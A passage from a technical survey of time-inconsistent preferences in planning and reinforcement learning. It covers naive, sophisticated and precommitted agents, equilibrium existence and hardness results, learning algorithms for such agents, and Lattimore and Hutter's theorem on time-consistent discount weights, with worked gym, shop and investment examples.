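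The proof of the first result is short. Let C(u) be the total cost that the sophisticated agent pays from node u onwards, C\*(u) the lowest possible cost, and c(u, v) the cost of the step from u to v. Suppose that the agent goes to v, while the cheapest route goes through w. Since the agent preferred v,

c(u, v) + βC(v) ≤ c(u, w) + βC(w)

Dividing by β gives c(u, v)/β + C(v) ≤ c(u, w)/β + C(w). The left side is at least C(u), because 1/β is greater than 1. By induction backwards from the goal, C(w) is at most C\*(w)/β, so the right side is at most [c(u, w) + C\*(w)]/β, which is C\*(u)/β. The argument requires the agent to compare options using the true C(v). A naive agent uses C\*(v), the cost it would incur if it behaved perfectly from then on, and nothing limits how far its actual cost exceeds that.

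The ranking reverses when agents collect rewards instead of incurring costs. A naive agent always collects at least β times the largest possible total, while a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share of it. A ten-week version of the cinema example shows both effects. Let β be 1/2 again, and let the cost of the task or the value of the treat start at 1 and grow by a factor of 1.9 each week.

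| | Best possible | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the task | 1 | 323 | 1.9 |
| Value of the treat | 323 | 170 | 1 |

These are worst cases, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how the agents compare on typical networks. Foresight can also raise total costs in particular networks. Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 can choose between two routes. On the first, it pays 10 now and 1 at the next step, though it can put off that last payment for one more step and pay 1.9 instead. On the second, it pays nothing now and 21.8 at the next step. The naive agent expects to pay 10 and then 1 on the first route, which it counts as 10.5, against 10.9 for the second. It takes the first route, puts off the last payment, and pays 11.9 in all. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, counts the first route as 10.95, and takes the second, paying 21.8. This choice is better by 0.05 under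 the preferences it has at the start, and worse only if all costs are counted equally, which none of the agent's selves does.

An agent may also know that it has a bias but misjudge its strength. Kleinberg and colleagues find that if the agent overestimates its bias, believing that β is some smaller number b, its total cost is at most 1/b times the minimum. They also find that if it underestimates the bias, even slightly, it can do as badly as a naive agent. In the ten-week task, an agent whose β is 0.5 but who believes it is 0.6 always expects to do the work next week, so it waits every week and its total cost is 323. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that most people underestimate their bias.

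### Side effects of foresight

Unlike the naive agent at the gym, a sophisticated agent never starts a project that it will later abandon, because it knows in advance whether it will finish. But a larger reward can make it less willing to start. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with β = 1/2, which is equivalent to counting immediate effort double and everything later once. A project takes an effort of 3 now, followed by either 3 at the next step or, if the agent puts this off, 5 at the step after. The agent goes ahead if it at least breaks even.

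- With a reward of 9, the last self would refuse the effort of 5, which it counts as 10. The middle self knows that delay would forfeit the reward, so it finishes at once. The first self counts the whole effort as 6 + 3 = 9 and starts.
- With a reward of 10, the last self would make the effort. The middle self can now afford to delay, and prefers to, since it counts the delayed effort as 5 and the immediate one as 6. The first self counts the whole effort as 6 + 5 = 11 and does not start.
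- With a reward of 11, the first self starts again, although it knows that the middle self will delay.

The agent's choices can also depend on an option that it never takes. Lattimore and Hutter construct a problem in which the first self weighs the three rewards ahead by 2, 1 and 2, and the second self weighs the two that remain by 3 and 1. The first self can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and pass the decision on. The second self then chooses between 3 followed by nothing and 1 followed by 3. The first self values the three possible sequences as follows:

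- 4, 0, 0: 8
- 1, 3, 0: 2 + 3 = 5
- 1, 1, 3: 2 + 1 + 6 = 9

The first self would like the last of these, but the second self values 3 followed by nothing at 9 and 1 followed by 3 at 6, so the first self takes the 4. When the tempting reward is only 1 instead of 3, the second self no longer wants it, and the agent ends up with 1, 1, 3. Both 4, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 3 were available in both problems, yet the agent chose a different one each time. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no single discount function can reproduce sophisticated behaviour in general. Inferring such an agent's preferences from its choices requires knowing which temptations it was avoiding.

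### Several equilibria

A sophisticated agent with the two-step view may leave the endless chain of rising offers at either the first or the second step. It waits if it predicts that it would leave at the next step, because the larger reward there is within its view. It leaves now if it predicts that it would wait at the next step, because any reward from waiting would then be beyond its view.

Leaving and waiting must therefore alternate along the chain, which gives two equilibria. In one, the selves at odd steps would leave, so the agent exits at the first step with a reward of 1/2. In the other, the selves at even steps would leave, so the agent exits at the second step with a reward of 2/3. There are more equilibria when the agent sees further ahead. If it sees ten steps, every tenth self would leave, and the agent can exit at any of the first ten steps, with rewards from 1/2 to 10/11.

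Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between the two equilibria because it moves first, and that it should wait for the 2/3. But waiting works only if the second self then leaves, and the second self will leave only if it expects the third to wait. If it expects the third to leave, it will wait. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which expectation the selves share. Lattimore and Hutter call this question "surprisingly understudied" and consider it another reason to give agents time-consistent discounting.

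Cutting the chain short removes the ambiguity, but in a rather arbitrary way. With 100 offers, the last self must leave or get nothing, so the selves at even steps leave and the agent gets 2/3. With 101 offers, the selves at odd steps leave and the agent gets 1/2. The extra offer changes what the first self does, even though it is too far ahead for that self to see or care about. The naive agent gets 100/101 on the chain of 100 offers, so here too foresight hurts an agent that is waiting for a treat.

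### Whether an equilibrium exists

An endless problem has no last step from which to work backwards, so the existence of an equilibrium needs proof. Lattimore and Hutter credit Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973), among others, with proofs for Strotz's consumer. Their own proof covers agents that act in an uncertain environment and may change their discount function with age. They set all rewards after step n to zero, solve this shorter problem by backward induction, and let n grow. The resulting policies may not converge. On the chain, they alternate forever between two answers. But there is always an infinite sequence of values of n for which the policies converge, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that the limit is an equilibrium of the endless problem. On the chain, the even and odd values of n lead to two different equilibria.

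These policies may depend on the whole history, but programs usually look for a policy that depends only on the current state. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a deterministic equilibrium of this kind may not exist. The chain suggests why. Its selves can alternate between leaving and waiting because each step is a different state. If every step were the same state, a deterministic policy of this kind would have to choose the same action each time. Some problems with only two states have no such equilibrium unless the agent randomises. Under exponential discounting, by contrast, randomising never raises the best value an agent can achieve.

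Bayraktar and colleagues prove that a randomised equilibrium does exist for problems with finitely many states and general discount functions. Their method is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus to the agent's payoff for spreading its choices over many actions. The size of the bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out it is. The best response to a given later policy is then unique. It chooses action a in state s with a probability (strictly, a probability density) proportional to

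exp( [ reward now + expected value of later rewards ] / λ )

The bonus makes the best response change smoothly with what the later selves do, whereas without it a tiny change in their behavior can make the best response jump from one action to another. This smoothness allows the use of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a suitable bounded set to itself sends at least one point to itself. Here the map takes each policy to the best response to it, so a policy sent to itself is its own best response and therefore an equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. Bayraktar and colleagues then let λ shrink to zero and show that these equilibria lead to an equilibrium of the original problem.

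Cao and Wang extended the method in 2026 to infinitely many states and to rewards without an upper limit. Their proof also covers sources of conflict other than discounting, but it requires limits on how fast rewards grow from state to state, and the process must tend to drift back from extreme states. They also show that if the agent discounts strongly enough, the problem that includes the entropy bonus has only one equilibrium, and repeated replanning converges to it.

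These theorems all require the value of distant rewards to fade away, which rules out an agent with ordinary hyperbolic discounting that receives a steady reward forever. As one fix, Lattimore and Hutter mention raising the hyperbolic curve to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum of the weights finite and keeps almost the same shape.

### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Existence proofs that take a limit do not provide a way to compute the policy. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, give a construction for an agent that always discounts exponentially but changes its γ from one step to the next. This agent's preferences can also reverse. With a γ of 0.95, it prefers a reward of 110 in four steps to one of 100 in three. If γ falls to 0.75 at the next step, it prefers the 100.

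Suppose that γ approaches a limit as time passes. Except at finitely many values of that limit, where policies tie, all selves after some step T have the same optimal policy, so they can follow it. The program then works backwards from T, calculating each earlier self's best response using that self's own γ.

In one example, the agent takes an action that it would not take under either discount factor alone. It would stay in its starting state if γ were 0.1 throughout, and move to a second state if γ were 0.8 throughout. When γ is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 afterwards, the agent predicts that if it stays, its more patient next self will make a move that gives no reward at first. It therefore prefers to take a reward of 4 at once and go to a third state, which gives a reward of 3 at every step from then on.

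Gan and colleagues also prove that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the length of its description. The result holds even when γ changes only once, dropping to 0 after step T. The usual problem, with a constant γ, is solvable in polynomial time.

The proof translates a problem with a constant γ and a deadline into one where γ changes. The problem with the deadline is already just as hard, so the proof does not show that conflicting preferences themselves make planning hard. The difficulty comes from the deadline. Writing that γ will change after a million steps takes only seven digits, but the agent may need to work back through all million steps. The hardness disappears if T is small, or if one measures the running time against T itself. Gan and colleagues also show that a program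 can find an approximate equilibrium, in which no self can gain more than a small amount by deviating, in a time that depends mainly on how quickly γ converges.

### Replacing the Bellman recursion

Both constructions assume that the agent knows how its environment works. An agent that has to learn this from experience usually relies on the Bellman recursion, which fails here because tomorrow's Q-value reflects tomorrow's preferences. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, add a correction. For an agent whose conflict comes from discounting, it amounts to

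Q today = reward now + E[ Q tomorrow ] − ( E[ later rewards as tomorrow's self weighs them ] − E[ later rewards as today's self weighs them ] )

In the gym example, one policy is to buy the membership and exercise. Exercising is worth −1 to tomorrow's self and +2 to today's. The formula gives −1 + (−1) − (−1 − 2) = +1, which is the correct value of the policy evaluated at the entrance.

The two terms for tomorrow's self cancel in this case, so most of the work of computing the correction is in the last term. To compute it, the agent has to know how today's self weighs rewards that later selves will bring about. Lesmana and Pun have the agent keep a separate estimate for every pair of a self and a later date. Each estimate is the expected reward on that date, weighed as that self weighs it, and it follows an ordinary recursion because a given self's weights do not change. The method requires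 many estimates, since a problem with ten steps has 45 such pairs and each pair needs a value for every state and action. The agent needs still more if a self's weights also depend on the state it was in.

The same approach handles objectives that include a variance, but the agent must also keep track of its expected final wealth. If the agent values a plan at its mean minus half its variance, today's value is the average of tomorrow's values minus half the variance of tomorrow's expectations. In the coin-toss problem, an agent that will take 4 after heads expects 4 after heads and 0 after tails. These have an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so the value before the toss is 2 − 4/2 = 0, which matches the direct calculation.

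A method for improving the policy has to change as well. Standard policy iteration evaluates the current policy, switches every state to its best action, and repeats, and a theorem guarantees that no state's value ever falls. With conflicting preferences this theorem fails, because a change that benefits a later self may harm an earlier one. Lesmana and Pun's alternative, backward policy iteration, goes through the steps from last to first:

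1. At each step, calculate the Q-values of all actions, assuming that later selves follow the policy as already revised in this round.
2. If some action is strictly better than the present one, switch to it.
3. Otherwise, keep the present action, even if another is equally good.
4. After the first step of the problem, begin a new round, and stop when a whole round changes nothing.

Values may fall at early steps during this process, so Lesmana and Pun measure progress by comparing two successive policies at the latest step where their values differ. They prove that the newer policy is always better there, so the algorithm can never return to a policy it has left. If there are finitely many states and actions, the algorithm must stop, and the policy it stops at is an equilibrium. When the agent can compare all actions at each step, the first round finds the equilibrium and the second only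 confirms it.

The rule about ties is necessary because a self that is indifferent between two actions can still affect earlier selves by switching from one to the other. The earlier selves would have to adjust to each switch, and the algorithm might never stop. Under exponential discounting, these switches don't affect earlier selves, since actions that are equally good for one self are equally good for the selves before it.

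Lesmana and Pun also derive learning versions of the algorithm, including one that resembles Q-learning, and illustrate the approach on an investment problem. An investor divides wealth between a risky and a riskless asset in each of several periods, and maximises expected final wealth minus c/2 times its variance. Their formulas imply that the equilibrium investor puts the following amount into the risky asset, however rich or poor the investor has become:

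(m − r) / ( c v (1 + r)^n )

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the risky asset's return in one period, r is the interest rate, and n is the number of periods left after the current one. The learning program does not know m or v. It invests randomly chosen amounts in a simulated market, fits its value estimates to the results, and then adjusts the amount for each period, starting with the last.

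This is an easy test of the method because Lesmana and Pun supply the mathematical form of the Q-values in advance. The program has to estimate only the last period's Q-values from data and can calculate the rest. In most problems, an agent would have no such formulas and would need to learn all the Q-values from experience.

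## The precommitted answer: keep to the first plan

A precommitted agent locked in the gym and a resolute agent that stays by choice both carry out their first plan. The lock doesn't change the agent's later preferences, but it prevents the agent from acting on them. Resoluteness requires the agent to act against its preferences at the time, and philosophers disagree about whether that can be rational.

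### Binding oneself

Strotz described two kinds of precommitment. An agent can make its later actions irrevocable, or it can arrange a penalty for its later self. He took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens sing but fears that they will lure him into danger. Chrisoula Andreou recounts in *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) that Odysseus tells his companions to tie him to the mast and to resist his attempts to get free. He expects his preferences to reverse and plans for it. An agent behind a locked gym door will also look for another way out, unlike a resolute agent.

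A penalty can be as effective as a lock. Inside the gym, the agent values going home at 0 and exercising at −1, so a fine of just over 1 for leaving makes it exercise, and it never pays the fine. If the fine were due one step later, the agent would weigh it half as much, so the fine would have to be above 2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who wants to save for retirement but always prefers to start after one more indulgence. She could join a scheme that deducts money from her pay starting next month, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Because of the notice period, leaving would give her nothing extra to spend today, which removes much of the temptation.

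### Paying to lose an option

Only an agent that expects to break its plan has a reason to accept a penalty in exchange for a lock. At the entrance of the gym, the sophisticated agent can get 0 without a lock and +1 with one, so it would accept a penalty of up to 1. The naive agent would accept no penalty because it expects to exercise anyway, although a lock would improve its outcome by 2. Neither the resolute agent nor an exponential discounter needs a lock.

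Sophisticated agents therefore precommit when they have the means. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who becomes short-sighted in the evenings and pours the alcohol away in the morning. They call this precommitment, but the policy they then define is the sophisticated one. A sophisticated agent with no way to bind its later choices can only take a detour around the temptation or give up the plan.

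The economist Peter Hammond gave a well-known example in 1976. A potential addict most wants to try a drug and then stop, and would rather never try it than become addicted. But after trying it, the person will prefer to continue. A naive person becomes addicted and a sophisticated one abstains. Only someone who is resolute, or who can remove the option of continuing, gets the outcome they most wanted.

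Removing an option never helps an agent with consistent preferences, because the agent could decline it anyway. Economists can therefore learn about changing tastes from the sets of options that people want to face. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) start from an agent's preferences between whole decision problems and state conditions under which these preferences identify Strotz's consistent planner.

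How much an agent will pay to commit to its first plan depends on when it gets the offer. The agent that expects a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days values them today at $3.23 and $3.44. If it is sophisticated, it would pay up to 21 cents today to remove the $100 option. On day 20 it would pay about 8 cents, and from day 22 on it would pay nothing, because by then it prefers the $100.

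### A learning agent that binds itself

Animals sometimes bind themselves too. In 1970s experiments, some pigeons that chose a small early reward over a larger late one would remove the small option in advance if they could, and did so more often when the choice was further away. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, looked for a learning rule that could produce this behaviour.

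A simulated agent first chose between a free state and a bound state. After 100 steps, the free state offered a choice between a reward of 10 one step later and a reward of 50 after 50 steps, while the bound state led only to the reward of 50. The agent consisted of 1,000 learners, each discounting exponentially at its own γ, with the γs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It acted on the average of the learners' values, which approximates hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. After training, the agent in the free state chose the small reward over the large one by 5.2 to 1, but at the first choice it preferred the bound state to the free one by 2.3 to 1.

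As a smaller example, suppose there are only two learners, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the choice is between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 30 five steps later.

| | Value for γ = 0.5 | Value for γ = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the choice: 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| At the choice: 30 | 0.9 | 17.7 | 9.3 |
| Five steps earlier: 10 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Five steps earlier: 30 | 0.03 | 10.5 | 5.2 |

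The impatient learner always prefers the 10, and the patient learner always prefers the 30. But five more steps of delay shrink the impatient learner's values to a small fraction of their size, so the patient learner's values dominate the average and the agent as a whole prefers the 30.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish also tested three other models that discount hyperbolically in simple tasks, and none of them precommitted. Each stores a single value for every state. If a model assigns the small reward a higher value than the large one, the value of the free choice lies between the two, and is therefore higher than that of the large reward alone. The delay before the choice discounts the free choice and the large reward alone in the same way, so it cannot reverse their order.

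The agent with many learners is sophisticated, because its value for the free state reflects how often it actually takes each reward there. It binds itself if the large reward looks better from the first decision. When this decision comes D steps before the choice, exact hyperbolic discounting gives the condition

50/(1 + k(D + 50)) > 10/(1 + k(D + 1)), or D > 11.25 − 1/k

With k = 1, the agent needs at least 11 steps' notice. In the simulations, agents were also more willing to bind themselves when the temptation was small and immediate. For example, if k = 1, a reward of 5 now and a reward of 10 one step later have equal value at the moment of choice, but 100 steps earlier the 5 has only half the value of the 10.

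More surprisingly, Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that impatient agents were less willing than patient ones to bind themselves at short notice, but more willing at long notice. Exact calculation with the same rewards gives the following ratios of the bound state's value to the free state's:

| | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| k = 1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The result for long notice depends on how the agent chooses. These figures assume that it picks each option with a probability proportional to its value, which fits the ratios in the simulation. The agent with k = 1 takes the small reward 84% of the time and the agent with k = 0.1 takes it 52% of the time, so the impatient agent gains more by binding itself. If both always took the option they preferred, the ratios at 100 steps would be nearly equal, at about 3.4 and 3.5.

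The behaviour was also fragile. In one test, reducing the number of learners from 1,000 to 100 barely changed the discount curve, yet the agent stopped binding itself. Raising the highest γ from 0.99 to 0.999 restored the behaviour. A reward 150 steps away keeps 22% of its value at γ = 0.99 and 86% at γ = 0.999, so a single learner with a very high γ can determine whether the agent binds itself.

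This model has to experience the outcomes many times before it binds itself. People may bind themselves in new situations by reasoning that if they go to the bar, they will drink. Kurth-Nelson and Redish think that repeated experience and reasoning probably both play a part. In 2010 they knew of no experiment that had offered people this kind of choice. *Conquering the inner couch potato* later offered it in tasks that required effort or waiting.

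### What the first plan looks like

Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the plan that a precommitted or resolute agent follows has a simple form. Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, proves that it consists of one rule for the first step and, from then on, the policy that is optimal under plain exponential discounting. The proof starts by taking the factor βγ out of all the delayed rewards:

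V(s) = E[ r₀ + βγ r₁ + βγ² r₂ + βγ³ r₃ + … ]

= E[ r₀ + βγ ( r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ) ]

= E[ r₀ + βγ V_exp(s₁) ]

Here V_exp(s₁) is the ordinary exponential value of the next state under the rest of the plan. The later part of the plan affects the total only through this term, so the agent should make it as large as possible. The optimal exponential policy does so from every state at once. The first action then has to maximise

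r(s, a) + βγ E[ V\*_exp(s′) ] = (1 − β) r(s, a) + β Q\*_exp(s, a)

where the stars mark the values of the optimal exponential policy. This expression is also the naive Q-value. A naive agent therefore applies the first-step rule at every step, whereas a precommitted agent applies it once. Eshwar also gives a learning algorithm that finds both parts of the plan from experience.

Eshwar's example is a shop that can hold two items. An item costs 5 and sells for 9, and each unsold item costs 2 a day to store. Daily demand is 0, 1 or 2 items, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the best plan is as follows:

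| Stock in the morning | Order on the first day | Order on every later day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the shop is empty, ordering one item brings an expected profit of 1.8 today, and ordering two brings 0.3. Under exponential discounting, the second item is worth buying because of later sales. On the first day, β cuts the value of those sales by 70%, so the shopkeeper orders one item and plans to order more starting the next day. A naive shopkeeper makes this same plan every morning, and so never restocks to two.

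With other discount functions, the plan may have more than two parts. Skalse and Abate describe a state in which an agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) can take a reward of 2 immediately or 3 at the next step. If the agent starts in this state, the rewards are worth 2 and 1.5, so it takes the 2. If it starts two steps earlier, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4, so it plans to wait for the 3. The right action in this state therefore also depends on how many steps have passed, but on nothing else in the agent's history. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the agent only needs to know whether this is the first step.

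### The argument for resoluteness

Strotz accepted precommitment but rejected resoluteness, because he thought it irrational to keep to a plan merely because it was once the best. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resoluteness in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), arguing that a resolute agent can do better by its own standards at every stage.

The shop is an example of this. For any day after the first, the table shows the value of three arrangements under the shopkeeper's biased preferences on that day.

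| Stock in the morning | All selves follow the plan | All selves use the first-step rule | Only today's self departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 20.6 |

A naive shopkeeper gets the values in the second column. A sophisticated one can get the same values, because the first-step rule is an equilibrium. At every stock level, each self would rather have all selves, including itself, follow the plan than have all of them do as they please.

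The objection is that today's self does not choose for all the others. If the others will follow the plan anyway, a self with an empty shop gets 11.4 by ordering one item and 10.6 by following the plan. By its own preferences it has no reason to follow the plan, and neither does any later self. The objection concerns single actions, whereas McClennen compares ways of making decisions.

In a problem that repeats forever, a sophisticated agent can close this gap without being resolute. Suppose each self expects later selves to follow the plan as long as nobody has broken it, and to use the first-step rule forever after the first breach. With an empty shop, complying is then worth 10.6 and departing 9.4, so each self complies because it prefers to at the time. The psychologist George Ainslie similarly predicted in 1975 that a person who sees one choice as settling many later ones may resist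 a temptation they would give in to if it stood alone. The arrangement fails if the problem has a known last day, because the last self has nothing to lose by departing, so neither does the self before it, and so on back to the start.

McClennen's argument therefore has to hold on its own in problems that occur only once. The usual test is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the person intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The person would receive the money before the time to drink and keep it whether or not they drank. Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but someone who knows they will see no reason to drink the toxin cannot sincerely intend to drink it,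 and so gets nothing.

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier reply that a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves their concerns, even when this requires an action that doesn't serve them. People who can keep to such a plan get the million, unlike those who reconsider every action on its merits. On this view, someone who was right to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. Many philosophers find this conclusion unacceptable. The benefits of being resolute explain why someone would want to become resolute, but they do not obviously give a person who already has the money a reason to make themselves ill.

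The gym is a harder case for McClennen. Once inside, the resolute agent would rather go home, so keeping to the plan is not better by its own preferences at every stage. The philosopher Michael Bratman offered a different argument for keeping to plans in cases of temptation. He held that a rational planner considers how it will view its choice once the plan is complete, and avoids changes that it will regret. At the end of the gym plan, the agent has finished the effort and is about to enjoy a reward of 30, so this condition favours exercising. In his later work, Bratman distanced himself from the idea that agents should act against their current preferences. He suggested instead that there may be rational pressure to change those preferences, which would remove the temptation.

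Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, favours a middle way that he calls wise choice. Wise choice drops sophisticated choice's assumption that what is rational at a later point depends only on what lies ahead. His main examples are agents whose attitudes to risk violate expected utility theory.

A program raises fewer of these difficulties because its designer can make it measure all delays from the start of the episode, so its later preferences won't conflict with its first plan. The designer still has to decide whether the program should keep to that plan.

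### Whose ranking measures success

One way to measure a policy's success is by the values the agent holds at the start, as at the entrance of the gym. There are at least two others, and they give different results for a shop that starts empty.

| Policy | First self's ranking | Long-run ranking (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Order one item, then follow the exponential policy | 11.4 | 33.8 |
| Follow the exponential policy from the start | 10.6 | 34.5 |
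| Use the first-step rule every day | 9.4 | 27.0 |

The precommitted plan is best by definition when plans are ranked by the first self's preferences. That ranking is the right measure of what an agent will pay to bind itself. For example, a sophisticated shopkeeper who expects to use the first-step rule every day would pay about 2 for a binding order schedule that starts tomorrow. But ranking plans this way gives the first self authority over all the others just because it came first.

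The long-run ranking sets β to 1. The agent would rank plans the same way before the first decision, when all the rewards are in the future and β reduces them equally. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge the people in their cinema examples from an imaginary earlier period like this. By this standard, even the precommitted plan contains a mistake, because its first order is too small. Using the standard means treating the bias towards the present as an error, which is plausible for someone who regrets every lapse but less so for someone who stands by them. A hyperbolic discounter weights rewards more equally the further away they all are, so its long-run ranking is by undiscounted total. Buying the gym membership and exercising then comes to −1 − 16 + 30 = 13.

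Another test calls one policy better than another only if no self prefers the other. By this test, the exponential policy is better than the first-step rule at every level of stock. But the test doesn't rank the first two policies in the table, because the first self wants to order one item and the next self would rather start with more stock. It also doesn't settle whether to exercise at the gym, because the self at the entrance is in favour and the self inside is against.

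If the first self's ranking is the standard, the result depends on when the agent makes its first plan. A shopkeeper who commits the day before opening will order two items on the first day, while one who commits on opening morning will order one. A program that restarts every morning and makes a new plan each time will order one item for an empty shop every day, as a naive agent would, even if it never departs from its plan between restarts.

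## Using only preferences that never conflict

A designer can avoid choosing between naive, sophisticated and precommitted planning by giving the agent preferences that never conflict. Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which discount weights produce such preferences.

### Which weights agree over time

Let w_n(t) be the weight that an agent gives, at step n, to a reward arriving at date t. Lattimore and Hutter allow a different set of weights at every step, so the agent may grow more or less patient with age. They call the weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are optimal by the weights of one step are also optimal by the weights of any other. Their theorem is that this holds if and only if, for every step n, there is a positive number α_n such that

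w_n(t) = α_n · w_1(t) for every date t from n onwards

One direction is easy to prove. If the weights at step n are α_n times the original ones, then the value of every plan from that step on is also multiplied by α_n. Since α_n is positive, the order of the plans doesn't change.

For the other direction, suppose that the weights at step n are not a rescaling of the original ones. Then for some date t₁ and later date t₂, the ratio w(t₂)/w(t₁) differs between step 1 and step n. (Lattimore and Hutter deal with weights of zero separately.) Let r be halfway between the two ratios, and let the agent choose at step n between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. A self prefers the later reward if its ratio is above r, and the earlier reward if its ratio is below r. Since r lies between the two ratios, the selves at steps 1 and n disagree.

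For the hyperbolic agent with k = 1, a reward in 31 days has 31/32, or 97%, of the weight of the same reward in 30 days. On day 30, that ratio is 50%. Halfway between them is about 73%, so if the agent is offered $73 on day 30 or $100 on day 31, it will prefer the $100 at first and switch to the $73 by day 30.

Strotz's result follows in two lines. If the agent applies the same curve afresh at each step, then w_n(t) = d(t − n). For n = 2, the theorem requires

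d(t − 2) = α₂ · d(t − 1) for every t from 2 onwards

Each further step of delay therefore divides the weight by the same number, α₂. Since d(0) = 1, the weight at a delay of m steps is γ^m, with γ = 1/α₂.

Ko and Huh describe exponential discounting as the case where two independent properties both hold: the weights multiply, and they depend only on delay. The theorem shows that consistency requires only the first. If an immediate reward always has weight 1, the theorem's condition becomes w_n(t) = w_1(t)/w_1(n), so the weight from step 1 to step t is the weight from 1 to n times the weight from n to t.

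| | Weight depends only on delay | Weight also depends on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Weights multiply (consistent) | exponential | any fixed set of weights for dates |
| Weights do not multiply | hyperbolic, restarted at each step | hyperbolic, with a k that changes with age |

### Weights tied to the calendar

The top right cell of the table covers many possible weightings, because a designer can choose any weights for the dates and have the agent keep them at every step. Lattimore and Hutter point out that all consistent weights have this form, apart from rescaling.

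Fixed-lifetime discounting gives all rewards up to a set date a weight of 1 and all later rewards a weight of 0. On the endless chain of rising offers, an agent with a lifetime of 100 steps waits for the hundredth offer and receives a reward of 100/101. An agent that always looks 100 steps ahead of its current step does not. The drawback is that the designer has to know the lifetime in advance.

Power discounting, which Lamont and colleagues included in their simulations, gives date t the weight t^(−β), where β is above 1 and is unrelated to present bias. The agent looks further ahead as it ages. With β = 2, about half of the remaining weight lies within the next 10 steps at step 10, and within the next 1,000 steps at step 1,000. This agent won't wait an extra day for a 10% larger reward if the smaller one is due by day 20, but it will if the smaller one is due on day 21 or later. Its preference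 between rewards on any two given dates stays the same over time, so its growing patience never makes it change a plan.

Lattimore and Hutter give two reasons for wanting a growing horizon. People's horizons seem to grow with age, since children plan a few months ahead and adults think about retirement. A growing horizon also helps an agent learn. An exponential discounter eventually stops exploring, because anything it might still discover would pay off too late to matter. If it repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, its losses can then grow in proportion to time, which a more farsighted agent can avoid.

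### Nearly consistent weights

A program may break the condition slightly, through rounding errors or because it can look only so far ahead. Lattimore and Hutter limit the damage for an agent that replans naively at every step. They measure its loss by the first self's weights, as the difference between the best plan's value and the value of what the agent actually does. With rewards between 0 and 1,

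loss ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_(T−1)

Here Δ_n is the sum, over all dates after n, of the absolute differences between the weights at step n and those at step n + 1. T is the first step from which the first self expects at most ε of remaining value, whatever the agent does. The weights must be on a common scale, because exponential weights that restart at 1 at every step look far apart until one multiplies each set by the right power of γ.

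If an exponential discounter can look only N steps ahead, each step forward brings one new date into view, so Δ_n is the weight of that single date. With γ = 0.95 and N = 10, the loss is at most 4.8 out of a possible total of 8.0. With N = 100, it is at most 0.12 out of 19.9.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that the bound can't be much improved in general. In their example, each self ignores the reward of the current step and gives full weight to later ones up to a fixed date. The first self plans to collect a reward of nearly 1 at every step. But each later self moves on towards slightly better rewards because it gives no weight to the current one. As a result, the agent ends up with nothing that the first self values.

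### Hyperbolic discounting as uncertainty about survival

Weights tied to dates can come from risk. If a promised reward may disappear at a constant rate λ, called the hazard rate, it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). Discounting by this probability is exponential. Peter Sozou proposed in 1998 that the agent may not know λ. If its belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, the expected probability of survival to time t is S(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic curve. Fedus and colleagues use the same mixture of exponential curves, written in terms of γ instead of λ.

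But surviving to time t is evidence against high hazard rates, because the agent would probably have died sooner under them. The agent's expected hazard rate therefore falls from k to k/(1 + kt), and the weight of a reward at a later time τ becomes S(τ)/S(t), the probability of surviving to τ given survival to t.

With k = 1, the agent that planned to wait for the $110 now compares on day 30:

- $100 now: 100
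- $110 tomorrow: 110 × 31/32 ≈ 106.6

The agent still prefers to wait. Dividing by S(t) only rescales the original weights, so by the theorem its preference never reverses. The earlier reversal, in which the value of the $110 fell to 55, happens only if an agent restarts its curve as if it had learned nothing from surviving 30 days.

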